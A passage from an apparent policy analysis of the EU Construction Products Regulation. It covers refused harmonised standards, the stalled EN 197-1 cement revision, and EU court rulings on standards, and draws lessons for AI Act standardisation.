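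Late feedback probably played a smaller part. Of the 115 consultant assessments requested up to November 2019, 13 concerned early committee drafts, 56 came at the enquiry stage, and 46 came at the final vote or later, when changes are hardest to make. Committees could have asked sooner, so they caused some of the delay themselves. But guidance was also slow to arrive. CEN-CENELEC's guidance on describing who checks a product is dated eight days before the 2019 event, and its technical boards made a checklist for harmonised standards compulsory only in 2021. A checklist agreed with the Commission followed in May 2023, nearly ten years after the CPR took full effect.

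The Commission's handling of European assessment documents slightly favours the standards bodies. These documents come from a separate organisation of technical assessment bodies and do not need a mandate. From 2014 to 2018 that organisation offered 324 of them, and the Commission published 217. The Commission was therefore willing to publish new construction specifications under the same law, and did so more readily when they did not depend on an old mandate. But these documents are narrower, often start from a single manufacturer's request and do not need agreement across a whole industry, any of which could make them easier to get right.

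The Parliament's 2021 resolution, as reproduced on the legislative tracking site Parltrack, listed unclear legislation, the lack of a "productive dialogue", and slow drafting and citation among the main problems. The dates mostly support this account. CEN's committees were responsible for faults they could have removed, and the Commission for leaving mandates in place for a decade and enforcing rules more strictly in 2019 than before. The published categories overlap, so it is unknown how many standards failed for each reason alone.

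### What the refusals say about safety

The refusals are weak evidence that committees wrote lax safety rules. In several of the most common faults, committees had asked for too much by adding requirements, thresholds or pass/fail criteria. A cited standard could therefore be less demanding than the draft the Commission refused, as it would be if the committee in the earlier example deleted its 90-decibel minimum to satisfy the Commission. National rules could still require louder alarms.

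The categories would reveal little laxity even if the standards were lax, because none of them covers a test method that makes products look better than they are. Reviewers mainly compare a standard with the law and its mandate, and an easy test can satisfy both. A member state that spots such a test can make a formal objection under Article 18. Formal objections had clearly been made before, because one fault in 2019 was a reference to a standard that the Commission had removed from the *Official Journal* after an objection. Opposition from a member state appears in only 2.9% of cases, and Mikkeli and Tinto did not record the reasons for it.

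In the percentages, a missing date also counts as much as a missing safety test. To find out whether the refused texts were better or worse than the editions they would have replaced, someone would have to compare each pair. A starting point is the table of standards it would not cite, with reasons, that the Commission sent to national representatives on 14 October 2019. The Czech standards office, ÚNMZ, later posted it as *Overview of unpublished candidate standards for harmonisation to the CPR*.

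## What missing construction standards did to manufacturers, and the case of cement

When the Commission declined to cite a revised construction standard, manufacturers usually had to keep using the old edition. Many were unsure which edition to test against, and makers of products that the old edition did not cover had to pay for an individual assessment or deal with each country's rules. Official reviews in Brussels and London describe these effects but give hardly any figures. Cement is the best-documented case. The 2011 edition of its standard is still the one with legal force in 2026, and it does not cover newer cements that would reduce the industry's carbon emissions.

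### How the old edition stays in force

Suppose the Commission cited the 2008 edition of a standard for roof membranes, and the coexistence period has ended. Manufacturers may now use only the 2008 test for the declaration of performance. In 2016 the committee publishes a new edition with a better test, but the Commission refuses to cite it. The 2008 test stays compulsory because only a new citation could replace it.

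The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) explains that manufacturers may use the 2016 edition voluntarily but cannot base a declaration of performance or a CE mark on it. A membrane manufacturer whose customers ask for results from the newer test therefore has to run both the older and the newer test, because the newer one alone cannot support a valid declaration.

Makers of new kinds of product may instead have no cited standard to use at all. This would happen to the maker of a plastic membrane if the 2008 edition covered only bitumen membranes and the 2016 edition, which added the plastic one, had not been cited.

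Refusals left the EU with an ageing set of compulsory standards. Most of the 444 cited standards first came into use between 2002 and 2009, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 305/2011* (2019), and committees wrote them in response to even older requests.

### What the official reviews found

The 2019 evaluation drew on the widest range of evidence. For the supporting study, which began in July 2017, consultants held 76 in-depth interviews in ten countries, mostly with industry associations, technical bodies and public authorities, and surveyed 101 stakeholders in the other 18. They also telephoned 736 companies, about half of them manufacturers. A separate public consultation received 641 replies.

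An estimated 82% of construction product manufacturers have fewer than ten employees, but only 12% of the businesses that answered the public consultation were that small. The telephone survey partly corrected for this, since 78% of the companies surveyed had fewer than 50 employees. The people who live and work in buildings were barely represented in the consultation, which received replies from one consumer organisation and nine non-governmental organisations.

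Respondents to the consultations identified standardisation as the most important problem in applying the CPR. The European Commission counted 142 rejections up to January 2019, slightly more than the 131 its officials later presented, and blamed poor quality control in the standards organisations. It denied that its handling of finished standards had caused most of the delay, but it was judging its own conduct. In 2022, however, it acknowledged that delays had built up in its assessment of standards and had created legal uncertainty. It asked for the equivalent of seven more full-time staff to run the new law.

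The evaluation's best-known figure is its estimate that the CPR costs €2.6 billion to €3.4 billion a year, at least twenty times what the Commission had predicted in 2008. This covers the whole law, mainly declarations and CE marking, and manufacturers would have borne most of the cost even if the Commission had cited every standard on time. The evidence for the estimate is also limited. One of the two underlying studies relied on 30 interviews and the other on 17, and companies rarely track their CPR costs separately.

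One of those studies, from 2016, also estimated the direct cost at 1.31% of annual turnover for firms with fewer than ten employees and 0.07% for large firms. A workshop with sales of €500,000 would pay about €6,500 a year, and a manufacturer with sales of €100 million would pay about €70,000. The exact percentages are doubtful, but the pattern is plausible because much of the paperwork is the same regardless of sales.

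The trade figures show little damage. A 2017 study of 25 construction products found no correlation between trade within the EU and the number of new or updated standards each year. Trade between member states grew from about 17% of production in 2007 to 23% in 2017, while the backlog was building. A large effect on total trade is therefore unlikely, although the 25-product study used data only up to 2015, before many of the refusals. Total trade figures would also barely reflect the loss of new products that never reached the market.

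For its 2022 impact assessment, the Commission compared five options, from leaving the CPR alone to repealing it. It used an expert survey from October 2019 and both a company survey and a public consultation from the second half of 2020. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such assessments, gave the first version a negative opinion in July 2021. It approved the revised version, with reservations, in January 2022.

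The new estimate of the CPR's annual cost, €2.56 billion, was close to earlier ones, but so few companies had replied that the European Commission advised "a great degree of caution". About €300 million of the total came from complying with national requirements. The Commission argued that countries add their own tests and approvals partly to fill gaps in the harmonised standards, so this figure comes closest to measuring what inadequate standards cost.

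Nobody can say how much of the €300 million results from refusals, because some national marks are older than the CPR and a standard can lead to extra testing even after the Commission has cited it. The standard for bitumen roof sheets offers four different fire tests, and a manufacturer who wants to sell throughout the EU has to run all four.

Companies' preferences suggest that the backlog was a serious nuisance but tolerable for most of them. Most stakeholder groups preferred to keep the existing law because they feared that a new one would cost them more, though many also wanted the Commission to fix standardisation. The Commission was arguing for a new law, so it had reason to stress how badly the old one was working.

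The British review is smaller and looks more closely at how manufacturers coped. The UK's regulator for construction products commissioned Harlow Consulting's *Evolution of the Construction Product Regulatory Landscape, December 1988* (2024), and the government released it in 2026. The consultants reviewed published documents, interviewed 42 people in the UK and the EU, and wrote case studies on heaters, fixings, adhesives and thermal insulation.

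Manufacturers told Harlow Consulting that they did not know which edition of a standard to test against. Many felt they ought to use the latest edition, although the law requires the cited one. Otherwise, manufacturers generally understood their duties and found compliance straightforward. Harlow Consulting found little hard evidence on costs. Its 42 interviews were enough to show that the confusion was real, but not how common it was. Because the consultants also searched the Commission's publications, their findings probably overlap with the Commission's reviews.

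Small firms made their case through Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents them in standards work and is partly funded by the Commission. SBS issued an undated joint statement, *Construction products manufacturers and contractors urgently need a standardisation system that works*, with two builders' federations and the manufacturers' association Construction Products Europe. All four had a stake in the outcome, since they wanted faster citation and more freedom for industry to propose technical solutions.

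They wrote that missing and outdated standards raised "direct or indirect costs", especially for small firms, but conceded that the economic damage was "not yet clear". This concession is more credible because it weakened their own case. The Commission's 2022 assessment describes the costs in almost the same words but omits the concession.

### Paying for an individual assessment

A manufacturer whose product falls outside the cited standards can still get a CE mark through a European assessment document. The manufacturer applies to a technical assessment body designated by a member state. If no suitable document exists, the assessment bodies' joint organisation, EOTA, writes one that explains how to test the product, and the Commission decides whether to cite it. An assessment body then assesses the manufacturer's product and issues a European technical assessment. On that basis, the manufacturer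 can draw up a declaration of performance and attach the CE mark.

Other manufacturers can use the same document, but each has to request and pay for its own technical assessment, whereas a single harmonised standard would have served them all.

EU legislators intended this route mainly for innovative products, but the European Commission reported in 2019 that the vast majority of assessments were for non-innovative ones. It also reported that about half the cited documents came from four product areas, including fixings and insulation kits, and suggested that the failure of standardisation might explain the high numbers. In 2022 it was more definite, stating that most new documents covered products that differed only slightly from those in existing standards.

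The impact assessment contains EOTA's yearly figures. The last column is the total of assessments under the newer documents and those under guidelines left over from the old directive.

| Year | Assessment documents cited | Technical assessments issued |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0 | 383 |
| 2015 | 19 | 636 |
| 2016 | 65 | 879 |
| 2017 | 71 | 1,151 |
| 2018 | 64 | 1,610 |
| 2019 | 13 | 1,103 |
| 2020 | 44 | 1,174 |

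Up to 2018, the figures fit the Commission's explanation well. Assessments quadrupled while citations of standards fell. But the European Commission also wrote that the yearly number was "growing rapidly", and its own table contradicts this, because the total fell by almost a third in 2019. Most of that drop came from the old guidelines, which EOTA was phasing out, but assessments under the newer documents fell too, from 972 to 831. (The 2019 evaluation gives higher totals for the same years, also from EOTA, so the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.)

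The alternative route was also becoming congested. EOTA registered 103 draft documents in 2019, and the European Commission cited 13. Commission staff had to review these documents as well as the standards, and in 2022 the Commission warned that the growing workload could paralyse the system. Innovative firms, which the route was meant to help, had the most to lose from waiting.

### Cement and the 2011 edition

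The main ingredient of ordinary cement is clinker, which manufacturers make by heating limestone and clay in a kiln. This releases a great deal of carbon dioxide, so cement that replaces some of the clinker with a material such as ironmaking slag usually has lower emissions. The European standard for common cements, EN 197-1, defines each type largely by its composition. If a new cement contains less clinker than any listed type allows, its maker cannot use the standard to get a CE mark until the standards committee revises the list, however well the cement performs.

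EN 197-1 was once the model for the whole system. CEN (2008) dates its adoption to 2000 and calls it the first harmonised European standard, presumably meaning the first for construction products. CEN revised it in 2011 to add cements with specific performance characteristics (Construction Briefing, *Updated cement standards guide*, 2017). *prEN 197-1*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, dates that edition to 4 October 2011. The CPR did not apply in full until July 2013, so the edition was written for the old directive.

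The committee had drafted a replacement within months of the CPR taking full effect. A catalogue entry from the standards retailer SAI Global, *PREN 197-1* (2013), dates the draft to 1 December 2013. The draft's table of contents includes a new annex on the CPR but keeps a chapter on "conformity criteria", a phrase from the old directive. Commission officials later cited both the old directive's vocabulary and pass/fail criteria as reasons for refusing construction standards. The cement draft may have had the same faults, but chapter titles alone cannot prove it.

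By the early 2020s the revision was stuck. Cembureau, the European cement industry's association, commented on the plans for the Commission's 2022 standardisation strategy in *Harmonised cement standards for the single market*. It complained of a "blockage" and blamed wider problems in how the Commission and CEN worked together. Cembureau wanted the Commission to control legal questions and exercise only "marginal oversight" of technical ones.

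The association did not name the disputed clauses or report that the Commission had formally refused a finished text. Stalled drafting may therefore have held up the new cement standard as much as refused citation did. Either way, the 2011 edition stayed in force for manufacturers.

LafargeHolcim, a large cement producer, also blamed a legal deadlock at the Commission, according to Global Cement's *Ternary cement advocates call on authorities to accelerate standardisation*. The company wanted to sell two new cements, CEM II/C-M, which is 50% to 65% clinker, and CEM VI, which is 35% to 50%. Its research director said it could make both in its existing plants. Such low-clinker cements could save about 127 kilograms of carbon dioxide per tonne, around 20% of the European average of 656. These figures come from advocates of the new cements, and the actual saving would depend on how much builders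 bought.

CEN then published the rules for these two types separately, as EN 197-5, without seeking harmonised status. It later did the same for cements containing recycled building materials, in EN 197-6. The new standards gave producers agreed European specifications, but nobody could base a CE mark on them. A producer who wanted to sell CEM VI in several countries had to satisfy the rules in each. Cembureau still expected the new cements to enter the market gradually, so the missing citation slowed their entry but did not prevent it. Nobody knows how much carbon dioxide the delay added, because calculating it would require sales figures for a market that did not develop.

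European assessment documents helped some producers, but they came late. In December 2025, the Commission cited one for blended cements (S&P Global, 2025), more than three years after CEN had published EN 197-5. Ecocem, which makes low-carbon cement, called it a "major milestone" in bringing such cements to market in Europe. The document allows producers to apply for a technical assessment, which they must obtain before using the CE mark.

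The committee needed a new request from the Commission to revise EN 197-1 itself. A standard written under an old request might also need a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, before the Commission could cite it, according to slides from the June 2023 webinar for drafting committees (CEN, 2023).

Preparing the new request led to another dispute, this time over CEN's refusal to write a standard for alkali-activated cements, which set with the help of an alkaline chemical and need little or no clinker. In *Joint letter draft standardisation requests for cement* (2025), the environmental standards coalition ECOS and 18 co-signatories complained that CEN would not accept a request for these cements. They urged the Commission to insist on a standard based on performance, regardless of ingredients. The signatories were campaigning for low-carbon cement, but the legal obstacle they described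 is real, because the Commission cannot force CEN to accept a request.

The current revision began on 9 July 2025, according to the German standards body DIN. The British standards body BSI published the draft, *BS EN 197-1 Cement* (2026), on 9 July 2026, more than twelve years after the draft of December 2013. In the title, "performance assessment and declaration", which is the language of the CPR, replaces "composition, specifications and conformity criteria".

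The cement association, now called Cement Europe, expects the revision to include both EN 197-5 and EN 197-6, according to its *Cement standards*. That would let the low-clinker types carry the CE mark through an ordinary harmonised standard. It would probably not help makers of alkali-activated cements, because EVS lists the draft's scope as calcium silicate cement. Meanwhile, the 2011 edition keeps its legal force. A Czech database entry, nlfnorm.cz's *EN 197-1:2011*, still lists it as harmonised and refers to a consolidated list from February 2026.

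### Which costs could arise under a voluntary scheme

Having to test to an outdated method is mainly a problem with compulsory standards, since an AI provider can stop using an old cited standard. But the provider would then lose the presumption of conformity, and a cautious customer might still ask for results under that standard. Some duplicate testing could therefore continue, but as a commercial choice.

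Most AI providers are also unlikely to face the situation that manufacturers of CEM VI cement faced, because they can assess their own systems and sell them throughout the EU without a harmonised standard. Extra national requirements are less likely because the AI Act itself sets the requirements for high-risk systems.

Uncertainty, on the other hand, can arise even when standards are voluntary. The manufacturers in the British study had two editions to choose from and did not know which to use. An AI provider without a cited standard has to work out what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means before testing anything. That work costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so the burden would probably fall most heavily on small providers, as it did in construction.

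Delay can also force companies to pay for outside assessment. Smith, a commentator on AI standards, cites cement as a precedent for the AI Act's late standards, but also gives a closer one from the EU law on radio equipment. Standards under that law are voluntary, but nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive check by a notified body on certain cybersecurity requirements until a harmonised standard covering them, EN 18031, became available in 2025. Smith gives no figures for the cost. Late AI standards could put providers of biometric systems in much the same position.

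The AI Act has no equivalent of the European assessment document, so a provider with an unusual technique cannot request its own specification to gain the presumption of conformity. This matters most if the cited standard prescribes particular techniques, as EN 197-1 prescribed ingredients. JTC 21 could avoid the problem by specifying the results a system must achieve and letting the provider choose the technique.

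## What the courts decided about construction standards

In disputes over construction products, the EU's courts decided that a cited standard is part of EU law, and that a member state that finds one inadequate may not simply add its own tests. A later case, mainly about toys, gave the public a right to read cited standards free of charge. The CPR differs from other EU product laws in making the use of standards compulsory, but the leading rulings did not depend on this, so they apply to AI more readily than much of the construction record.

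### Cracked floors in a Dublin youth centre

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. The specification called for floors laid on 225 millimetres of compacted crushed stone, which Irish Asphalt supplied. After the work ended, cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings and made the building unusable. The stone contained pyrite, an iron sulphide that can swell when exposed to air and moisture. The builder accepted responsibility, spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt in June 2008 to recover its loss.

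The Irish High Court found in 2011 that stone taken from the building did not meet the Irish version of EN 13242:2002, the harmonised standard for aggregates in civil engineering and road construction, mainly because of its sulphur content. Irish law adds terms to sales contracts requiring goods to be of "merchantable quality" and fit for their purpose, and the High Court held that Irish Asphalt had broken them. In December 2014, the Irish Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal on Irish law but referred several points of EU law to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In such referrals, the Court of Justice explains what EU law means and the national court then decides the case.

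The Irish judges first needed to know whether the Court of Justice of the European Union could interpret a text written by CEN, a private association. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court held that it could. It had already interpreted acts by bodies outside the EU institutions when those acts implemented EU law, and it had held that a measure did not need to be binding for the Court to interpret it. The Court also reasoned that a product that meets a cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity and can circulate throughout the EU, and that the standard's clauses determine whether a given product qualifies. It concluded that such a standard "forms part of EU law". In the Court's view, the standard had legal effects even though manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways.

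The Court also relied on the Commission's control over the work, which it described as "initiated, managed and monitored by the Commission". It cited the 1998 mandate for aggregates, under which the Commission had to approve CEN's work programme, examine any proposal to add characteristics, receive progress reports and confirm that the final drafts complied. The Court seems to overstate this supervision, because if it had worked as described, the Commission would probably not have needed to refuse more than a hundred finished construction standards.

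### What the Court left to national contract law

Irish Asphalt gained little from the standard's new status. EN 13242 refers to a particular laboratory test for sulphur, and the Irish judges asked whether a buyer could prove a breach only with that test, carried out when the stone was produced or delivered. Such a requirement would have hurt the builder's case, because its evidence came from stone dug out of a finished building.

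The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Irish court could accept tests other than those in the standard, including tests carried out later. The 1988 directive, which still governed the case, dealt with access to the market and did not harmonise the rules of proof in a contract dispute. The Irish court also did not have to presume that stone meeting the standard was merchantable or fit for its purpose, because the directive's presumption served only to let products circulate freely. Irish Asphalt could not escape the implied terms on the ground that Ireland had failed to notify them to the Commission, because the duty to notify covers technical regulations for products and these terms apply to sales of all kinds.

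A supplier can therefore sell a product lawfully throughout the EU and still lose a claim from the customer who bought it.

CEN had written the sulphur test, EN 1744-1:1998, without a mandate from the Commission. The Court did not decide whether such a text also becomes part of EU law when a harmonised standard refers to it. The same question would arise if an AI standard required providers to follow a method in an ISO or IEC document.

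Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling reached. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, thought it opened the way for EU judges to become more closely involved in technical standardisation. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, expected the Court to become more active in judging whether standards were lawful, as well as what they meant. They noted that the European Parliament had also called for more control in July 2017.

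Dingemann and Kottmann (2020), in *Legal Opinion On the European System of Harmonised Standards*, argued for a narrower reading, in which the Court had decided only whether it could answer the Irish questions and had not meant to subject standards to the conditions that apply to other EU law. The formal answer in the judgment supports them, since it mentions only the power to interpret. But the reasoning was broader, and the narrow reading has looked much weaker since 2024, when the Court used that reasoning to decide who may read a standard, an issue unrelated to questions from national courts.

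### Why Germany could not add its own tests

Two years before the Irish ruling, in *Commission v Germany*, the Court decided what a member state may do when it thinks a standard leaves something out. German building rules required some products that already had the CE mark to also have a national mark, the *Ü-Zeichen*, or a national approval. The Commission received many complaints, wrote to Germany in 2005 and 2006, and sued in February 2013.

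In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Europäische Kommission gegen Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2014), the Commission challenged the German system as a whole but gave only three examples: rubber-like pipe seals, mineral wool insulation and gates. The Court limited its ruling to those three. Germany argued that the standard for each product had a gap. The one for mineral wool, for instance, had no harmonised method for testing whether the material smoulders. Germany said an incomplete standard should count as a missing one, so that states could protect people with their own tests until CEN had filled the gap.

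Germany also said it had not used the official procedure for objecting to a standard because the Commission could then strike out the entire standard, which would shut the products out of the market. It added that the separate safeguard procedure, which lets a state withdraw a dangerous product, could not be used to prevent harm in advance.

The Court rejected these arguments without deciding whether the standards had gaps. Products with the CE mark were presumed fit for use, and states could not obstruct their sale or use. A state that considered a standard incomplete had to use the procedures in the directive. The Court reasoned that the directive would lose its practical effect if a state could act alone whenever it judged a product insufficiently safe. Finally, Germany argued that the EU treaties let states restrict trade to protect health. The Court replied that this exception did not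 apply because the EU had fully harmonised the rules for these products.

The ruling made the objection procedure very important, because if states may not fill a gap themselves, their citizens depend on the Commission to respond well when a state reports one.

### How the objection procedure worked in practice

Germany used the procedure in 2015 to raise six objections to construction standards, according to the Federal Ministry for the Environment's *Construction products* (2017). Two of them led to its first court challenge, over wood flooring and indoor sports surfaces. A second challenge concerned fuel tanks. The table compares these disputes with the 2014 case.

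| Product | Standard | What Germany said was missing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe seals | EN 681-2:2000 | A harmonised test method | German requirements unlawful |
| Mineral wool insulation | EN 13162:2008 | A test for smouldering | German requirements unlawful |
| Gates | EN 13241-1 | Full coverage of behaviour in fire | German requirements unlawful |
| Wood flooring and parquet | EN 14342:2013 | A test for certain harmful emissions | Commission kept the citation but excluded one clause; German challenge failed |
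| Indoor sports surfaces | EN 14904:2006 | A test for certain harmful emissions | Commission rejected the objection; German challenge failed |
| Plastic fuel tanks | EN 13341:2005 + A1:2011 | Tests of strength in earthquakes and floods | Commission kept the citation unchanged; German challenge failed |

The flooring dispute concerned volatile organic compounds, chemicals that evaporate from materials such as glue and varnish and can pollute indoor air. Clause 4.4 of the standard contained no European method for measuring the release of these and some other dangerous substances. Under the clause, manufacturers had to take account of the rules in the country where the flooring was used. Germany asked the Commission to withdraw the standard from the *Official Journal*, or at least to exclude the clause so that states could set their own rules.

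The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/133* (2017) accepted Germany's main criticism. The CPR required the standard to supply a method, and a reference to national rules was not a method. The Commission therefore excluded Clause 4.4. But it refused to let states fill the gap with their own rules, because it read *Commission v Germany* as holding that the harmonised system was exhaustive. This left Germany worse off than before, since the standard no longer even mentioned national rules on these emissions. The Commission decided the objection to the sports surfaces standard on the same day, 25 January 2017.

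Germany sued in April 2017. The Federal Ministry for the Environment warned that builders laying floors in nurseries and gymnasiums could no longer check whether the floors gave off harmful substances. As a party to the dispute, the ministry described the danger in strong terms. Neither decision stopped buyers from paying for a laboratory test, but Germany had lost the power to make every manufacturer test floors before sale.

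For fuel tanks, the concern was structural. The standard covered plastic tanks for storing heating oil, kerosene and diesel above ground, and Germany objected that it had no way to assess how they would hold up in an earthquake or a flood. Germany wanted the Commission to exclude such areas from the standard's scope or to withdraw the citation. (It had also objected to a standard for steel tanks in July 2015, as the European Commission's *Formal Objection against EN 12285-2:2005* records.)

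In *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1995*, the European Commission treated most of this as a complaint about how people install and use tanks, which the CPR does not regulate. It therefore declared the request to exclude earthquake and flood areas inadmissible. It also declined to withdraw the standard, noting that those it had consulted widely agreed the citation should stay. Germany could still ban or limit the tanks in such areas, as it already did.

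The Commission's distinction between a product's use and its properties is hard to apply to a tank. Where someone installs it is a matter of use, but whether its walls can withstand floodwater is surely a property of the product. Under the decision, a state may ban all plastic tanks from a flood zone, but it may not require a national performance test to identify those that would survive there. A state that wanted to exclude only weak tanks could therefore end up excluding strong ones too.

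The procedure was also slow. The flooring decision came 17 months after Germany's objection and the tank decision more than 26 months after, and neither produced a test.

### The failed German appeals

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed the flooring case (T-229/17) on 10 April 2019. The notice in the EU's Official Journal, *Wyrok Sądu z dnia 10 kwietnia 2019 r* (2019), confirms that the case concerned both flooring standards and lists the Commission's duty to give reasons among the issues. The fuel tank challenge (T-53/18) also failed, and the Court of Justice dismissed Germany's joined appeals (C-475/19 P and C-688/19 P), so the Commission's decisions stood.

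German industry was divided over the flooring judgment. Makers of wood-based panels welcomed it as a signal for other cases, according to EUWID's trade news report *ECG confirms European harmonisation of standards* (2019). For them, it meant fewer national tests. Builders, who have to answer for the finished structure, objected. Two of their associations, HDB and DBV (2019), called on governments to find a political solution and insisted that building safety must not take second place to the single market.

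German building rules still restrict emissions of volatile organic compounds from sports floors, according to *Surfaces for sports areas*, a notice from DIBt, the German building technology authority. But manufacturers cannot declare those emissions under EN 14904, and because of the 2014 ruling DIBt no longer issues national approvals for floors with the CE mark. Manufacturers may use an old approval as evidence until it expires. Builders therefore have to meet a limit for which neither the European system nor the national one now provides the usual proof.

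These disputes are the best evidence in the construction record that a gap in a standard can weaken protection. The refusals mostly concerned form, but in these disputes a government identified specific hazards, and the Commission agreed that the flooring standard was flawed. There is no count of people harmed by floors or tanks that would have failed a better standard, so the extent of the harm is unknown.

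### The right to read a standard

The members of CEN and CENELEC sell standards, including those the Commission has cited. Two non-profit organisations that campaign for public access to legal information, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four of the cited standards. Three covered toy safety, including chemistry sets, and the fourth covered a test used under EU chemicals law to detect nickel released from coated objects. In January 2019 the Commission refused the request in order to protect the copyright holders' commercial interests.

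The General Court of the European Union ruled against the two organisations in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2021). The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for them on appeal in March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024). EU law on access to documents lets the Commission withhold a text to protect commercial interests unless an "overriding public interest" requires disclosure. The Court of Justice found such an interest here and annulled the Commission's refusal.

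The Court started from *James Elliott*, which held that cited harmonised standards are part of EU law. The rule of law requires that people can find out what the law is, and they may need the text of a standard to check whether a product meets the legal requirements. The Court accepted that most harmonised standards are formally voluntary. But the presumption of conformity gives them legal effects, and a company that proves compliance another way may face extra cost and difficulty.

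The standards bodies stressed the limits of the ruling. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* welcomed the Court's decision not to follow the Advocate General, its independent adviser, who had proposed excluding harmonised standards from copyright. DIN's *ECJ strengthens the proven division of labour* maintained that the phrase "part of EU law" must be understood with restrictions, since private bodies still write the standards and their use is still voluntary. Both are right that the Court did not abolish copyright in harmonised standards, but it did not confirm that such copyright can exist either. It did not need to decide that question because it had already found for the applicants on the public interest.

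Much of the concern is financial. Fortuna (2024), in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding*, reported that the judgment could curb a lucrative business. The academic note *Is it really all about the money* also predicts serious consequences for organisations that fund their work through sales. How much revenue they lose depends on how the Commission gives access. A company that can read a standard on a screen may still pay for a copy it can search, print and share with its engineers.

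Since the ruling, the Commission's practice has fallen short of free publication. When an applicant asked for a set of standards in 2024, the responsible department missed its deadline, and the applicant complained in July. In November the department pointed to an online portal where people can obtain the documents by logging in with an EU account. It could not supply all of EN ISO 14020:2001, on environmental labels, because it held only the cover and foreword of the English version, as the European Commission (2025) later confirmed. The right of access covers documents the Commission holds, so applicants cannot use it to obtain what is missing from the Commission's files.

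ISO and IEC, the international bodies whose texts CEN and CENELEC often adopt, asked the General Court on 6 December 2024 to annul a Commission decision of 27 September 2024 granting access to international standards that belong to them, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Recours introduit le 6 décembre 2024* (2025). According to the journal's English notice, *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), they argue in case T-631/24 that the Commission should have consulted them, assessed the public interest in international standards separately from that in harmonised ones, and considered the effect on international relations.

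ISO and IEC's argument about separate treatment is the most important one for AI. If CEN and CENELEC adopt an ISO text as a harmonised standard, the same words are both an international standard and part of EU law. A court could hardly keep the international standard secret while making the identical harmonised standard public. ISO and IEC have a better case for documents that a harmonised standard merely refers to, a question that the sulphur test left open in *James Elliott*.

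### Did the rulings slow down citation?

Bitkom (2024), the German digital industry association, says that the Commission tightened its procedure in response to *James Elliott*. Dingemann and Kottmann give a similar account and say that the changes made efficient standardisation harder. The explanation is plausible because the Commission is more answerable for citing a text that counts as law, and because its own evaluation also links the heavier procedures to court rulings.

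But the Commission's duty to check standards is older than the 2016 ruling, in which the Court described the Commission as monitoring the work. The duty was already in Regulation 1025/2012. Before that, the Commission had given itself the duty in its 1998 aggregates mandate, which required CEN to submit final drafts so that Commission staff could confirm they complied.

Dingemann and Kottmann add that fear of having to pay damages is a poor reason for stricter checks. The EU is liable only for the Commission's own decisions, not for errors in the standard itself. Its liability extends only as far as the Commission's duty to assess, so checking more could increase it. Most claims would fail anyway, because a claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of the law and prove that it caused the damage. This argument is persuasive, even though it comes from one side of a long dispute. Dingemann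 and Kottmann wrote for Germany's economy ministry, and the *Official Journal* notice lists an M. Kottmann among Germany's lawyers in the flooring case.

The dates support only a limited version of the complaint. *James Elliott* came too late to have started the backlog, though it may help to explain the stricter checks of 2019. *Commission v Germany* was decided in October 2014, closer to when the backlog began. After that ruling, a state could no longer make up for a weak standard with a national test, which gave everyone a reason to examine new standards more carefully. The ruling may have contributed to the backlog, but the recorded grounds for refusal rarely included opposition from a member state.

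JTC 21 began work after all this had happened. Its members have known from the start that the Commission would treat a cited standard as law and check it accordingly, whereas the construction committees had to adapt partway through. Strict assessment may still delay AI standards, but the committee cannot attribute the delay to a change in the rules.

### What the rulings mean for AI standards

The reasoning in *James Elliott* should apply to any AI standard the Commission cites. The AI Act gives a cited standard the same kind of presumption as the directive in that case did, and that directive expressly kept standards voluntary. The reasoning does not cover a finished AI standard that has not yet been cited, because the Court relied on the legal effects of citation.

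Only a national court can refer a question about a standard's meaning to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Suppose a rejected job applicant sues over a recruitment system, and the provider says it followed the cited standard's test for bias. If the outcome depends on what that test requires, the judge can ask the Court, and a court of last instance normally must. The dispute may be between private parties, as in the Irish case, or between a company and a regulator. In *Anstar*, a Finnish company challenged a decision by the national safety and chemicals agency, and the Court had to interpret EN 1090-1, the standard for steel and aluminium structures.

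Challenging a standard in court is harder than asking a court to interpret it. According to Dingemann and Kottmann, member states can ask the EU's courts to annul a decision to cite a standard or a final refusal to cite one, and can also sue if the Commission fails to act on a standard that meets the requirements. Private parties face stricter conditions for bringing such cases. An applicant who thinks the bias test is too weak would probably do better to challenge the particular system in a national court.

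The Court limited the presumption in *James Elliott* to market access, and the AI Act's presumption likewise covers only the Act's own requirements. An employer who bought a poor recruitment system should therefore still be able to sue the provider under national contract law, using evidence from tests the standard does not mention, and the provider could not count on the standard to win. There is some doubt, because the Court stressed that the 1988 directive was only about removing barriers to trade, while the AI Act also protects health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider might argue that a law with broader aims gives its standards broader effects, but the wording of Article 40 makes that argument difficult.

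Regulation 1025/2012 requires the Commission to check that a standard satisfies the legal requirements, but the courts did not settle in these judgments how thorough that check must be. Dingemann and Kottmann argue for a light review, mainly of form, completeness and logical consistency. The Commission would not replace the committee's technical choices with its own. Such a review would have been enough to catch most of the recorded faults in construction drafts, but it would work badly for AI. An AI standard could contain a complete and consistent chapter on bias and still recommend a test that almost every system passes. Somebody at the Commission has to understand the test to decide whether it satisfies a legal duty to look for discrimination. The substantive review that the Commission has announced for AI standards is therefore closer to what the Regulation requires than a light review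 would be.

A light review would also be risky because states have little room to correct a weak standard afterwards. The AI Act's first recital prevents them from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. A government that found the bias test inadequate could probably not require a better one before sale, for the same reason that Germany could not require a smouldering test for mineral wool. It would have to make a formal objection, which the flooring and tank cases show can take a long time and may achieve little.

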